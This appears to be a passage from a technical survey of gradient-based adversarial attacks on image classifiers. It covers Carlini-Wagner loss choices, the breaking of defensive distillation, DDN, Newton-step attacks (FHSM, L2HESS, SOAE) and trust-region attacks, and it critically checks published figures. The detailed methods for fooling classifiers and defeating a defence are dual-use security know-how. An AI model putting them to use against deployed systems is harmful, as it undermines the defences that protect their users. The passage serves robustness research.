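They compared the tanh trick with two alternatives. Clipping the pixels after each step can disrupt an optimizer with momentum, because it changes the position outside the optimizer's own update. Clipping inside the objective lets a pixel drift far outside the box, where its derivative is zero and the gradient can't bring it back. The tanh trick was convenient, but clipping after each step gave slightly less distortion on MNIST. With their best loss and a random target label, the average was 3.41 for clipping after each step, 3.47 for tanh and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective.

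The choice of f mattered more. Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions, and the results below are for the tanh version with a random target on MNIST:

| Function to minimize | Average L2 distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target label | 4.35 | 100% |
| Highest other probability minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| The same, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| How far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
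| A logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Highest other logit minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| The same, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

Averages for the functions that sometimes failed include only the successes, which were probably the easier cases. All of these averages are about twice those in the paper's final evaluation, so they are useful mainly for ranking the functions. Cross-entropy always succeeded, while three other functions failed about half the time, so the table doesn't support Carlini and Wagner's claim that cross-entropy performed worst. But cross-entropy did need about 25% more distortion than the sixth function, the logit margin, which they chose.

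The one-pixel classifier from the previous section shows why the margin suits a penalty method. The target's logit starts 2 behind and gains 4 for each unit of change r. Minimizing r² + c · max(2 − 4r, 0) gives r = 0.5, which is on the boundary, for every c of 0.25 or more. Past the boundary the margin term is zero, so any further change only increases the distance term. With cross-entropy, only one value of c put the pixel on the boundary.

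Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of some loss functions to how their slopes change between an image and its adversarial version. Along that path, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. A loss built on the probability therefore needs a very large c for the optimizer to make progress at first, about a million on average for the fourth function. Near the boundary the slope is much steeper, and the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance term.

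They also apply this argument to cross-entropy, where it is doubtful because the logarithm cancels the flatness. At the original image, the slope of the target's cross-entropy is close to that of the logit margin. Some of cross-entropy's extra distortion probably comes from lowering rivals already behind the target, as in the earlier three-class example.

Even with the margin, c has to be chosen with some care. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes, because the first steps were driven mainly by the label term and did little to limit the distance. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works. For 70% of images, this c gave a distortion within 5% of the best achievable by varying c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

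The last change was the optimizer. They tried gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which uses running averages of each pixel's gradient and squared gradient to set that pixel's step size. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam converged substantially faster. They give no figures for this comparison, which didn't include L-BFGS.

Carlini and Wagner's attack displaced L-BFGS because it found better adversarial examples, not because it was faster. On ImageNet, their untargeted attack always succeeded, with an average distortion of 0.32 against 0.91 for DeepFool. To compare the seven functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 Adam iterations each, or 200,000 gradient evaluations per attack. They could have stopped much earlier, since Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations for 92% of attacks, but even 20 rounds of 1,000 is several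 times Tabacof and Valle's 3,000. They made up some of the time by attacking hundreds of images at once on a GPU.

### Defensive distillation

The strongest evidence against the L-BFGS attack was that defensive distillation stopped it. This defence trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before exponentiating them. The network's output probabilities then serve as labels for training a second network of the same shape at the same temperature. The second network runs with T set back to 1. In the original tests, the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

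Carlini and Wagner found that the second network learns larger logits to make up for the division by T during training. When it was trained at T = 100, the absolute values of its logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. With T back at 1, the softmax no longer divides these logits by 100, so it saturates, with one probability almost exactly 1 and the rest almost exactly 0.

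Suppose an ordinary network gives the true class a logit of 5 and the target class a logit of 0, so the target's probability is 0.0067. If distillation multiplies both logits by 100, that probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as 0. The derivative of the softmax is just as small and also becomes 0, so L-BFGS has no direction to move in and stops where it started.

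For a targeted attack, this failure comes from rounding. In exact arithmetic, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability, so here it would be almost −1. Code that computes p first and then takes its logarithm loses this value. An untargeted attack that tries to raise the true label's cross-entropy has a more basic problem, because its derivative really is close to zero when the network is that confident.

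Carlini and Wagner then ran L-BFGS with their own objective in place of cross-entropy, and report that it "does not fail". They add that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also fix the attack. Neither fix changes the optimizer, so the loss caused the failure. They don't give a success rate or a distortion for the repaired L-BFGS attack. Gradient-only attacks had failed in the same way, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why FGSM still failed after the division by T.

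Their own L2 attack succeeded on every image, with or without the defence:

| Target label | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that defensive distillation adds almost no value. Their attack's success rate supports this, but on CIFAR-10 the attack needed nearly twice as much distortion as it did without distillation. A separate test on MNIST supports their conclusion more clearly. As they raised the distillation temperature T from 1 to 100, the average distortion of their attack showed no trend (a correlation of −0.05), while an older attack's success rate had dropped from 91% to 0.5% over the same range.

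### Dropping the search over c

Like the 2013 attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a full optimization for each value of c. In 2019, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues removed the penalty in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. They had found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, so no single value suited them all.

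Their attack, DDN, keeps the perturbation at a set length and adjusts that length as it goes. Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the input gradient of the cross-entropy and rescale it to a fixed length.
2. Add it to the current perturbation.
3. If the current image already has a wrong label, shorten the allowed length by 5%. Otherwise, lengthen it by 5%.
4. Rescale the perturbation to the allowed length and clip the pixels to the box.

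The allowed length starts at 1. A hundred reductions of 5% bring it down to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that survives rounding to 8 bits, so 100 iterations are enough to reach any smaller solution that might exist. Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives the average L2 distortion of untargeted attacks:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, full search | Gradient evaluations it used | Carlini-Wagner, one c, at most 100 iterations | DDN, 100 iterations |
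|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 1.592 | 1.456 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.173 | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.986 | 0.383 |

DDN was within 5% of the full search on MNIST and better on the other two datasets, though it missed 0.4% of the ImageNet images. DDN took under 10 minutes on the 1,000 ImageNet images, while the full search took more than 35 hours. Rony and colleagues tuned the learning rate and c separately for each dataset in the 100-iteration Carlini-Wagner runs but did not tune DDN's settings, so the comparison doesn't favour DDN.

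DDN also uses cross-entropy, which had worked badly in the older attacks, mainly because they combined it with a penalty with a fixed c. DDN rescales the gradient, so its changing size is no longer a problem, and checks the label directly when deciding whether to shrink the perturbation. Rony and colleagues then used DDN for adversarial training, with 100 iterations per training step. On CIFAR-10 they did this only for the last 30 passes through the data, after 200 passes of ordinary training. This brought the 2013 paper's search for the closest adversarial example into the training loop, where Goodfellow and colleagues had thought it would take too much computation.

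### L-BFGS and Adam on the same loss

None of these papers compared L-BFGS and Adam on the same loss with equal numbers of gradient evaluations. The evidence against L-BFGS as an optimizer is therefore indirect. DeepFool beat the L-BFGS attack, and the Carlini-Wagner attack beat DeepFool, but the second result varies between studies. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner measured an average distortion of 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for their own attack. Rony and colleagues, using the same architecture but a different DeepFool implementation, measured 0.180 and 0.154. On ImageNet, they measured lower distortion for DeepFool (0.380) than for the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.469), although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of images.

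A fair test would give both optimizers the logit margin and the same schedule for c, and would count the trial steps in the L-BFGS line search as gradient evaluations. It isn't obvious which would do better. L-BFGS-B assumes a smooth objective, but the margin has a kink at the decision boundary, where the solution lies. On the other hand, plain gradient descent matched Adam's final quality in Carlini and Wagner's test and was only slower, and curvature estimates are supposed to speed up convergence.

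Later authors usually give computation and memory as the reasons. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, write that attackers "gradually shelved" the Hessian and its approximations because of these demands. This is a good reason to avoid the full Hessian, but a weaker one to avoid L-BFGS, which never forms that matrix. The most computationally demanding parts of the 2013 attack were the repeated solves for c and the thousands of iterations, and the gradient-only Carlini-Wagner attack had both.

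### L-BFGS in attack libraries

Software made the change harder to reverse, because researchers often evaluate a defence with whatever attacks their library provides. CleverHans' *attacks module* documents an L-BFGS attack with 5 rounds of search over c and up to 1,000 iterations, but it is written for TensorFlow 1, which CleverHans no longer supports, according to its README. In the same module, the attack by Sabour and colleagues on a network's internal activations replaces L-BFGS with small gradient steps, 10 by default.

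MindArmour, a security toolbox for the MindSpore framework, also includes an L-BFGS attack. The code in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs*, from release 0.7, calls SciPy's optimizer and cites Tabacof and Valle.

Foolbox 2.3.0 listed two L-BFGS attacks, one of which used the network's output scores without needing its gradients. The current documentation lists neither, but includes the Carlini-Wagner attack, DDN, DeepFool and several newer minimum-distortion attacks. The developers rewrote Foolbox from scratch for version 3 so that it would run natively in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX and attack images in batches. They don't say why they left out L-BFGS. The library still includes the virtual adversarial training attack, which its documentation describes as second-order.

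## What happens when an attack takes a Newton step?

The 2013 attack estimated curvature from gradients it had already computed. An attacker can also use Hessian-vector products to solve for the Newton step, −H⁻¹g. For ReLU classifiers, which include most of the image networks discussed here, this step lowers the loss. The Newton attacks below reverse its sign so that it raises the loss, but the resulting attack is not very effective.

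### Root-finding and optimization

"Newton's method" can refer to two different methods. One looks for a zero of a function f(t) by following the tangent line to zero, which changes t by −f/f′. The other looks for a maximum or minimum of f by applying the same step to the slope f′, which changes t by −f′/f″.

Suppose that raising one pixel by t changes the logit margin to 2 − 6t + 4t², so the label changes at t = 0.5. Newton's method for root-finding uses the margin of 2 and the slope of −6 to move to t = 0.333, and two more steps take it to 0.467 and 0.498. Newton's method for optimization uses the slope and the second derivative of 8 to move to t = 0.75, where the margin is lowest. An attacker who wants the smallest change needs the root, which the optimization step overshoots by 50%.

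DeepFool is a root-finding attack and doesn't use the Hessian. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify its two-class form as the normal flow method and as gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size. They report that DeepFool usually fooled a network in fewer than three iterations. Jang, Wu and Jha, in *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe NewtonFool, a simple attack based on gradient descent that applies root-finding to the probability of the original class. Despite its name, NewtonFool doesn't use the Hessian either.

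### The input Hessian of a ReLU classifier

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, every layer of the network is linear, so the logits s are a linear function of the pixels:

s = Wᵀx + b

Column k of W is the input gradient of the logit for class k. W and b are constant within a region of images and change when the image crosses into another region, where some unit has switched. The boundaries between regions have no volume, so anything true throughout the interiors holds "almost everywhere".

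The logit margin is the difference between two of these linear functions, so its input Hessian is zero almost everywhere and the Newton step doesn't exist. The margin can still bend at the boundaries, where its gradient jumps. For example, two ReLU units can compute 1 − |t|, which has a peak at t = 0 but a second derivative of zero everywhere else, so the second derivative at a single point doesn't show the bend.

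Cross-entropy has a Hessian because the softmax is curved. Let p be the list of class probabilities, and let e be a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The input gradient is

g = W(p − e)

Within a region, only p changes as the image moves. The derivative of p with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule then gives

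H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

Singla, Wallace and colleagues derived this formula in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) to study saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a prediction. Yao, Gholami and colleagues had already proved in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) that the same matrix is positive semi-definite almost everywhere, meaning that the loss never curves downwards in any direction, and that its rank is at most the number of classes. Their proof covers networks that use ReLU units and convolutional or fully connected layers, with or without batch normalization.

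Both facts follow from the formula. Take any change d to the image, and let a = Wᵀd be the list of changes it makes to the logits. Then

d·Hd = Σ pₖaₖ² − (Σ pₖaₖ)²

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the class probabilities, so it can't be negative. With the logits of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, raising only the second logit by 1 gives a variance of 0.18.

The variance is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, because such a shift doesn't change the softmax output. The rank of H is therefore at most one less than the number of classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the dataset has 10 classes, so H has at most nine directions with curvature. In every direction perpendicular to those, all the logits change equally and the loss stays constant until some unit switches.

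The low rank also lets Singla and colleagues avoid storing the full Hessian, which has one row for each of the 150,528 pixel values. They compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors from a square matrix with one row per class, which is 1,000 by 1,000 for ImageNet.

Yao and colleagues point out that a positive semi-definite H doesn't make the loss convex, because the loss can bend downwards where units switch on or off. In networks with smooth units, such as sigmoids, H has another term from the curvature of the logits, which can be negative. The rest of this derivation concerns ReLU networks.

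### Where the Newton step goes

When H is positive semi-definite, the quadratic model of the loss is convex, so the Newton step −H⁻¹g goes to the model's minimum, whereas an untargeted attacker wants to increase the loss.

H has low rank and therefore no inverse, so H⁻¹g here means the shortest vector that H maps to g. For cross-entropy, this vector always exists. If the gradients of the logits are linearly independent, the Newton step raises the true class's logit by 1/p_y relative to every rival, where p_y is the true class's probability, and leaves the differences between the rivals unchanged. Multiplying diag(p) − ppᵀ by a vector of logit changes that is 1/p_y for the true class and 0 for the others gives e − p, and multiplying that by W gives −g, as the Newton equation requires.

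The one-pixel classifier from the earlier sections has a margin of 2 − 4r, so its true class starts with probability 0.88. The slope of its loss is 0.48 and the curvature is 1.68, so the Newton step is −0.28. Without the box, this step would raise the margin by 1.14, which is 1/0.88.

Reversing the sign gives +H⁻¹g, which lowers the true class's logit by 1/p relative to every rival. This raises the loss, but a confident network has p close to 1, so a single step lowers the margin by only about 1, even if the margin is 10. An attacker can rescale the step to use the full perturbation budget.

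Rescaling the reversed Newton step doesn't fix its direction. The step narrows the logit gap between the true class and every rival by the same amount, even for rivals with almost no chance of overtaking it, while the gradient weights each rival by its probability. Suppose there are ten classes whose logit gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and one rival has nearly all the remaining probability. The gradient then points almost exactly along the shortest path to the boundary with that rival, and the reversed Newton step must be about 34% longer to reach that boundary. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the rivals, the two directions are the same.

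The Newton step divides the slope in each direction by the curvature there, which suits a search for a minimum. An attacker should instead favour directions with strong upward curvature, because the loss rises faster the further the image moves along them, but +H⁻¹g gives these directions the least weight.

### The best step within an L2 budget

The attacker wants to maximize g·d + ½ d·Hd over all changes d of length at most ε. A convex model has its maximum at the edge of the ball, so the best d has length ε. At that point the gradient of the model, g + Hd, must point straight outwards, because otherwise the attacker could slide along the surface to a higher value. So g + Hd = λd for some number λ, which gives

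d = (λI − H)⁻¹g

Several values of λ can give a vector of length ε, and the correct one is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of H. To see why this is enough, compare d with any other change u of the same length. Substituting g = (λI − H)d into the model shows that d beats u by

½ (d − u)·(λI − H)(d − u)

This can't be negative if no eigenvalue of H exceeds λ. The argument also holds if H has negative eigenvalues, as it can in networks with smooth units, provided λ isn't negative.

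The budget ε determines λ. When ε is small, λ is large, so H has little effect and d points nearly along the gradient. As ε grows, λ falls towards the largest eigenvalue of H and d turns towards the corresponding eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature. If g has no component in that direction, λ may reach the largest eigenvalue before d reaches length ε, and the attacker then adds a component along the eigenvector to make up the difference.

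The table compares four steps whose length equals the budget, ε = 0.5, when g = (1, 1) and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 1.

| Direction | Change to the two pixels | Modelled rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step, −H⁻¹g | (−0.05, −0.50) | −0.41 |
| Reversed Newton step, +H⁻¹g | (0.05, 0.50) | 0.68 |
| Gradient, g | (0.35, 0.35) | 1.39 |
| True maximizer, with λ ≈ 12.03 | (0.49, 0.09) | 1.80 |

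The reversed Newton step puts nearly all its budget into the pixel with low curvature and gains less than half as much as the gradient step. The true maximizer puts its budget into the other pixel and gains 29% more than the gradient step. At ε = 0.05, it gains only about 1% more.

An attacker can compute this maximizer from Hessian-vector products with the Lanczos method, without forming H. Singla and colleagues derive almost the same formula by subtracting a penalty λ₂‖d‖² from the quadratic model instead of limiting the length of d. Their solution is (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹g. They require 2λ₂ to exceed the largest eigenvalue of H, and set it to that eigenvalue plus 20.

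They also show that H can make little difference when the network is confident. Suppose the true class has probability p and the rest is spread evenly over a large number of classes. Then H is approximately

H ≈ ggᵀ / (1 − p)

The gradient g is the only direction with curvature, so the maximizer and +H⁻¹g both point along g. The even spread is an idealization, but a single dominant rival has the same effect because H then has only one direction of curvature. For a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, the solutions with and without H nearly matched when the network was confident and differed when it wasn't.

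*SmoothHess* (2023), a paper on interactions between input features, tests attacks that use the plain Hessian of the predicted class's probability. Adding the Hessian to the gradient generally made the attacks stronger on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. But SmoothGrad, a first-order method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, gave stronger attacks than the plain gradient and Hessian together in every case except MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.25. This is plausible for ReLU networks, because averaging over nearby images picks up the bends between linear regions, which the plain Hessian misses.

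### FHSM and L2HESS

Yao and colleagues included two Newton attacks in a study of how the batch size used in training affects a network's robustness. FHSM is FGSM with the reversed Newton step, H⁻¹g, in place of the gradient, so its perturbation is ε · sign(H⁻¹g). L2HESS rescales H⁻¹g to length ε. They approximated H⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient algorithm, which they say is possible because the Hessian is positive semi-definite. They don't discuss what this property means for the direction of the step.

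The experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. The L∞ budgets were 0.1 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and the L2 budgets were 2.8 and 1.2. The table gives the undefended networks' accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | Budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| FGSM | L∞ | 60.37% | 15.25% |
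| FGSM, ten steps | L∞ | 77.27% | 4.46% |
| FHSM | L∞ | 82.04% | 29.64% |
| L2 gradient step | L2 | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| L2HESS | L2 | 33.21% | 22.93% |

Both Newton attacks were weaker than the matching one-step gradient attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, FHSM left about twice as many images correctly classified as FGSM did, although FHSM needs more gradient evaluations to solve for the step.

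On MNIST, ten-step FGSM was weaker than a single step, although repeated steps should normally help at the same budget. The ten-step attack may have used a poor step size, so it isn't a reliable baseline there. The comparisons between one-step attacks don't depend on the ten-step result.

The L2 attacks were much stronger on MNIST partly because their budget was larger. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 2.8, so the L2 budget allows every perturbation that the L∞ budget does, and many others.

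Taking the sign can make the Newton direction worse. Suppose g = (1, 0.5), and H has 2 on its diagonal and 1.8 in its other two entries. Because the off-diagonal entries are positive, changing both pixels in the same direction raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, FGSM raises both pixels, and the quadratic approximation gives a rise in loss of 1.70, the maximum within the budget. H⁻¹g has opposite signs for the two pixels, so FHSM raises one and lowers the other, for a predicted rise of only 0.30. The inverse favours combinations of pixel changes whose curvature effects cancel, which is useful only for minimizing the loss.

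Yao and colleagues write that the second-order attacks look good on MNIST but are weaker than gradient attacks in most of their CIFAR-10 experiments. Their MNIST accuracies don't support the claim about MNIST, because the Newton attacks were weaker than the gradient attacks there too. The claim may refer to the networks they trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST, the network trained on L2HESS examples averaged 91.3% accuracy over the five attacks, compared with 87.6% for the one trained on FGSM examples. But the network trained on L2 gradient examples with the same budget as L2HESS averaged 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 49.7% after FHSM training and 62.5% after FGSM training.

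They offer two explanations for the weak results on CIFAR-10. The first is numerical. The input Hessian H is a matrix of about 3,000 by 3,000 with a rank of at most ten, which they report caused trouble for the conjugate gradient solver. They planned to design preconditioners, which transform a linear system to make it easier to solve. Low rank alone shouldn't stop conjugate gradient, because g lies in the range of H and the solver would finish within ten steps in exact arithmetic. But when a network is confident, the entries of both g and H are tiny, so rounding errors could matter.

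The other explanation is that an attack should push the image towards the decision boundary, not just maximize the loss. Yao and colleagues had found that neither the input gradient nor the input Hessian predicted robustness. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with batches of 512 images had less than half the average gradient length on test images, and less than half the largest Hessian eigenvalue, of one trained with batches of 32. Yet its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.02 was 12.9%, compared with 31.2% for the network trained with smaller batches. This is a fair point about loss-based attacks, but it doesn't explain why FHSM did worse than FGSM, which also tries to maximize the loss.

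Yao and colleagues don't consider that H⁻¹g may be the wrong direction for an attack even when computed exactly. This is likely, because the formula for H implies that the reversed Newton step gives every rival class equal weight. Their experiments don't separate this explanation from the numerical problems, but a run with (λI − H)⁻¹g in place of H⁻¹g would have done so.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) uses the Newton direction only to choose the point where PGD starts. It estimates H⁻¹g with BFGS, without a line search. A poor direction does less harm here because PGD computes a new gradient at each later step.

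### SOAE: Newton steps in a Krylov subspace

Four years later, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, reported much better results for a similar attack, which they call SOAE. They set out to maximize the quadratic model of the loss within the budget. Setting the model's derivative to zero gives d = −H⁻¹g, but their formula omits the minus sign. If H is positive semi-definite, the correct sign would have produced an attack that lowers the loss. The step they used, H⁻¹g, is the reversed Newton step again, and it doesn't maximize the model within the budget.

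To compute H⁻¹g, they approximate each Hessian-vector product from the gradients at x and x + ηv, as in the finite-difference method that Martens gives, with a small step size η. They feed these products to GMRES, an algorithm that solves a linear system by searching a Krylov subspace. Unlike conjugate gradient, GMRES doesn't need H to be positive definite. One iteration of the attack works like this:

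1. Compute g at the current image and use it as the first guess for the solution d. The error in this guess is g − Hg, which gives the first basis vector.
2. Multiply the newest basis vector by H, remove the parts that lie along earlier basis vectors, and rescale what is left to get the next one.
3. Find the combination of basis vectors that, added to the first guess, brings Hd closest to g. This is a least-squares problem with as many unknowns as there are basis vectors, so it is small.
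4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining error falls below a set fraction of the initial error.
5. Move the image a short way along d, and project it back into the budget if necessary.

For an ordinary ReLU network on CIFAR-10, H has a rank of at most nine, so in exact arithmetic GMRES should finish within nine products. At the error thresholds that Qian and colleagues recommend, it took 65 to 117, which suggests that errors in the finite differences slow it down. They found that the finite-difference step η should be no more than 10⁻⁵. A step that short along a basis vector changes each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ on average. That is only about three times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers from 0.5 to 1, so rounding could distort the products considerably. Some ReLU units may also switch on or off between the two images.

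Qian and colleagues compared SOAE with FGSM, 20-step PGD, AutoAttack and ASOD, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. ASOD is an earlier second-order attack. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) describes a second-order attack that assumes the gradient vanishes and uses a random direction to estimate the best second-order direction.

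They tested networks trained with standard training and six other methods. PGD training and TRADES use first-order adversarial examples. SOAR and SCORPIO add penalties based on second-order approximations of the loss, and STN trains on ASOD examples. SOAT, their own method, trains on SOAE examples. The table gives the ResNet18 network's remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | ASOD | SOAE |
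|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.54% | 0.14% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| PGD | 80.64% | 42.86% | 40.59% | 40.32% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 85.61% | 45.38% | 41.34% | 43.49% | 40.26% |
| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 19.66% | 45.08% | 35.45% |
| STN | 83.03% | 52.34% | 38.00% | 48.15% | 37.98% |
| SCORPIO | 86.58% | 49.56% | 39.27% | 46.82% | 38.75% |
| SOAT | 85.47% | 54.72% | 45.98% | 47.73% | 49.27% |

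SOAE was stronger than 20-step PGD on every one of these networks. Qian and colleagues also claim that it outperforms AutoAttack, with the SOAR network as the only exception on CIFAR-10, but in their own results AutoAttack was also stronger on the network with standard training and the one trained with SOAT. Including the WideResNet networks, SOAE was stronger in 8 of 14 cases and AutoAttack in 6. SOAE's lead was at most 3.5 percentage points, while AutoAttack led by 16 to 19 points on the SOAR networks.

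The SOAT row matters most for judging SOAE as an attack. On a network trained against SOAE examples, SOAE left 49.27% accuracy, more than AutoAttack or ASOD. Someone who tested this network only with SOAE would overestimate its robustness. SOAT worked as a defence on CIFAR-10, since the networks trained with it had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

SOAE's best results came on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 40.31%, compared with 48.66% for AutoAttack and 55.37% for PGD. It also beat AutoAttack by about 3 to 7 points on the networks trained with TRADES, SOAR and SOAT.

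Some of the other figures raise doubts about the experiments. The SOAR-trained ResNet18 has exactly the same accuracy on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, both without an attack (87.95%) and under PGD (56.06%), which looks like a copying error. After adversarial training, the ResNet18 networks classified only 86% to 88% of unmodified MNIST digits correctly, while Yao and colleagues' much smaller network still classified at least 98.7% correctly after training on perturbations three times as large.

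Qian and colleagues also report that SOAE's images are closer to the originals than those of other attacks, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio. They give a ratio of 74.7 decibels for FGSM on CIFAR-10. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 8/255, which should give about 30 decibels, so the scale of these measurements is unclear.

The SOAE paper claims to prove that SOAE has an advantage over PGD. Its proof bounds the gap between the loss that SOAE achieves and the highest loss possible within the perturbation budget. The bound depends on the budget and on the gradient, Hessian and third derivatives of the loss. But the derivation assumes only that SOAE's perturbation stays within the budget, so the same bound holds for PGD, for random noise and for leaving the image unchanged.

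The comparison with PGD also doesn't account for compute. Qian and colleagues report that SOAE needs fewer than 4 iterations to match what PGD does in 7 or 20, but at their recommended settings on CIFAR-10, one SOAE iteration uses more gradient evaluations than a 20-step PGD run. They don't report how PGD performs with the same number of gradient evaluations or with several random restarts, so SOAE's lead could come from the extra computation.

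## How do trust-region and leading-eigenvector attacks use the Hessian?

FHSM and SOAE solve for a stationary point of the quadratic model, then scale the result to fit the budget. A trust-region method first sets a radius within which to trust the model, then looks for the best step inside it. For an L2 limit, that step has the form (λI − H)⁻¹g derived in the previous section, which favours directions of strong upward curvature instead of avoiding them.

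### The trust-region attack

Several of the researchers behind FHSM later built an attack this way. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, work with the logit margin against one rival class. They usually choose the rival with the smallest margin relative to the length of the margin's gradient, which is the class that DeepFool's linear model puts closest. The attack then repeats these steps until the label changes:

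1. Model the change in the margin as m(d) = g·d + ½ d·Hd, where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of the margin.
2. Find the step d that makes m(d) lowest, among steps no longer than the current radius.
3. Take the step and clip the pixels to the box.
4. Divide the actual change in the margin by the predicted change m(d).
5. If this ratio is above 0.9, multiply the radius by a fixed factor greater than 1. If it is below 0.5, divide the radius by that factor. Otherwise, leave the radius alone.

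The attack keeps the radius between upper and lower limits. Textbook trust-region methods undo a step that turns out badly, but this attack keeps every step. The paper's pseudocode for the ratio subtracts the new margin from itself and always gets zero, so an implementation needs to use the definition in the paper's text.

For ReLU networks, the Hessian H is zero almost everywhere, so Yao and colleagues drop the quadratic term. The best step is then the radius times −g/‖g‖ for an L2 limit, or the radius times −sign(g) for L∞. This is gradient descent on the margin with an adjustable step length. Only the ratio of actual to predicted change in the margin still reflects curvature. It moves away from 1 when units switch on or off along the step and change the margin's gradient.

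The margin 2 − 6t + 4t² from the previous section, which reaches zero at t = 0.5, shows how the radius changes. The attack starts at t = 0 with a radius of 0.1, which is multiplied by 1.5 when it grows. The linear model predicts a change of −0.6 in the margin and the actual change is −0.56, so the ratio is 0.93 and the radius grows to 0.15. The next two ratios are 0.88 and 0.85, so the radius stays at 0.15. The attack moves to t = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, then changes the label at 0.55, which is 10% further than necessary.

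Including the quadratic term makes the model of this margin exact, so the ratio is always 1 and the radius keeps growing. The attack moves to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.475, then jumps to the lowest point of the margin at 0.75. It takes the same four steps and overshoots by 50%. A better model helps the attack lower the margin, but the attack doesn't aim for the boundary as DeepFool does, and it relies on a small radius to keep the final step short.

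### Distortion and time

Yao and colleagues tested one version with the adaptive radius and another with a small, hand-tuned fixed radius. The table gives the average perturbation length as a percentage of the image's length, for L2 attacks that reduce accuracy below 0.1%.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Fixed radius | Adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
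| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The trust-region attacks made smaller changes than DeepFool on every network. The Carlini-Wagner attack made somewhat smaller changes than the trust-region attacks on CIFAR-10 but clearly larger ones on ImageNet, where its changes were also larger than DeepFool's. Its ImageNet runs, which used Foolbox's code, may have stopped before they converged. On three of the four ImageNet networks, its largest change to a single image was still smaller than the trust-region attacks' largest.

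The trust-region attacks had a larger advantage over DeepFool when the attacker had to reach the hardest rival class. On ResNet-50, the average change was 0.31% for both trust-region versions and 0.52% for DeepFool. On the wide ResNet, the reported worst-case change was 8.74% for DeepFool and 6.23% for the trust-region attack, which is 1.4 times smaller, although the paper claims 3.9 times.

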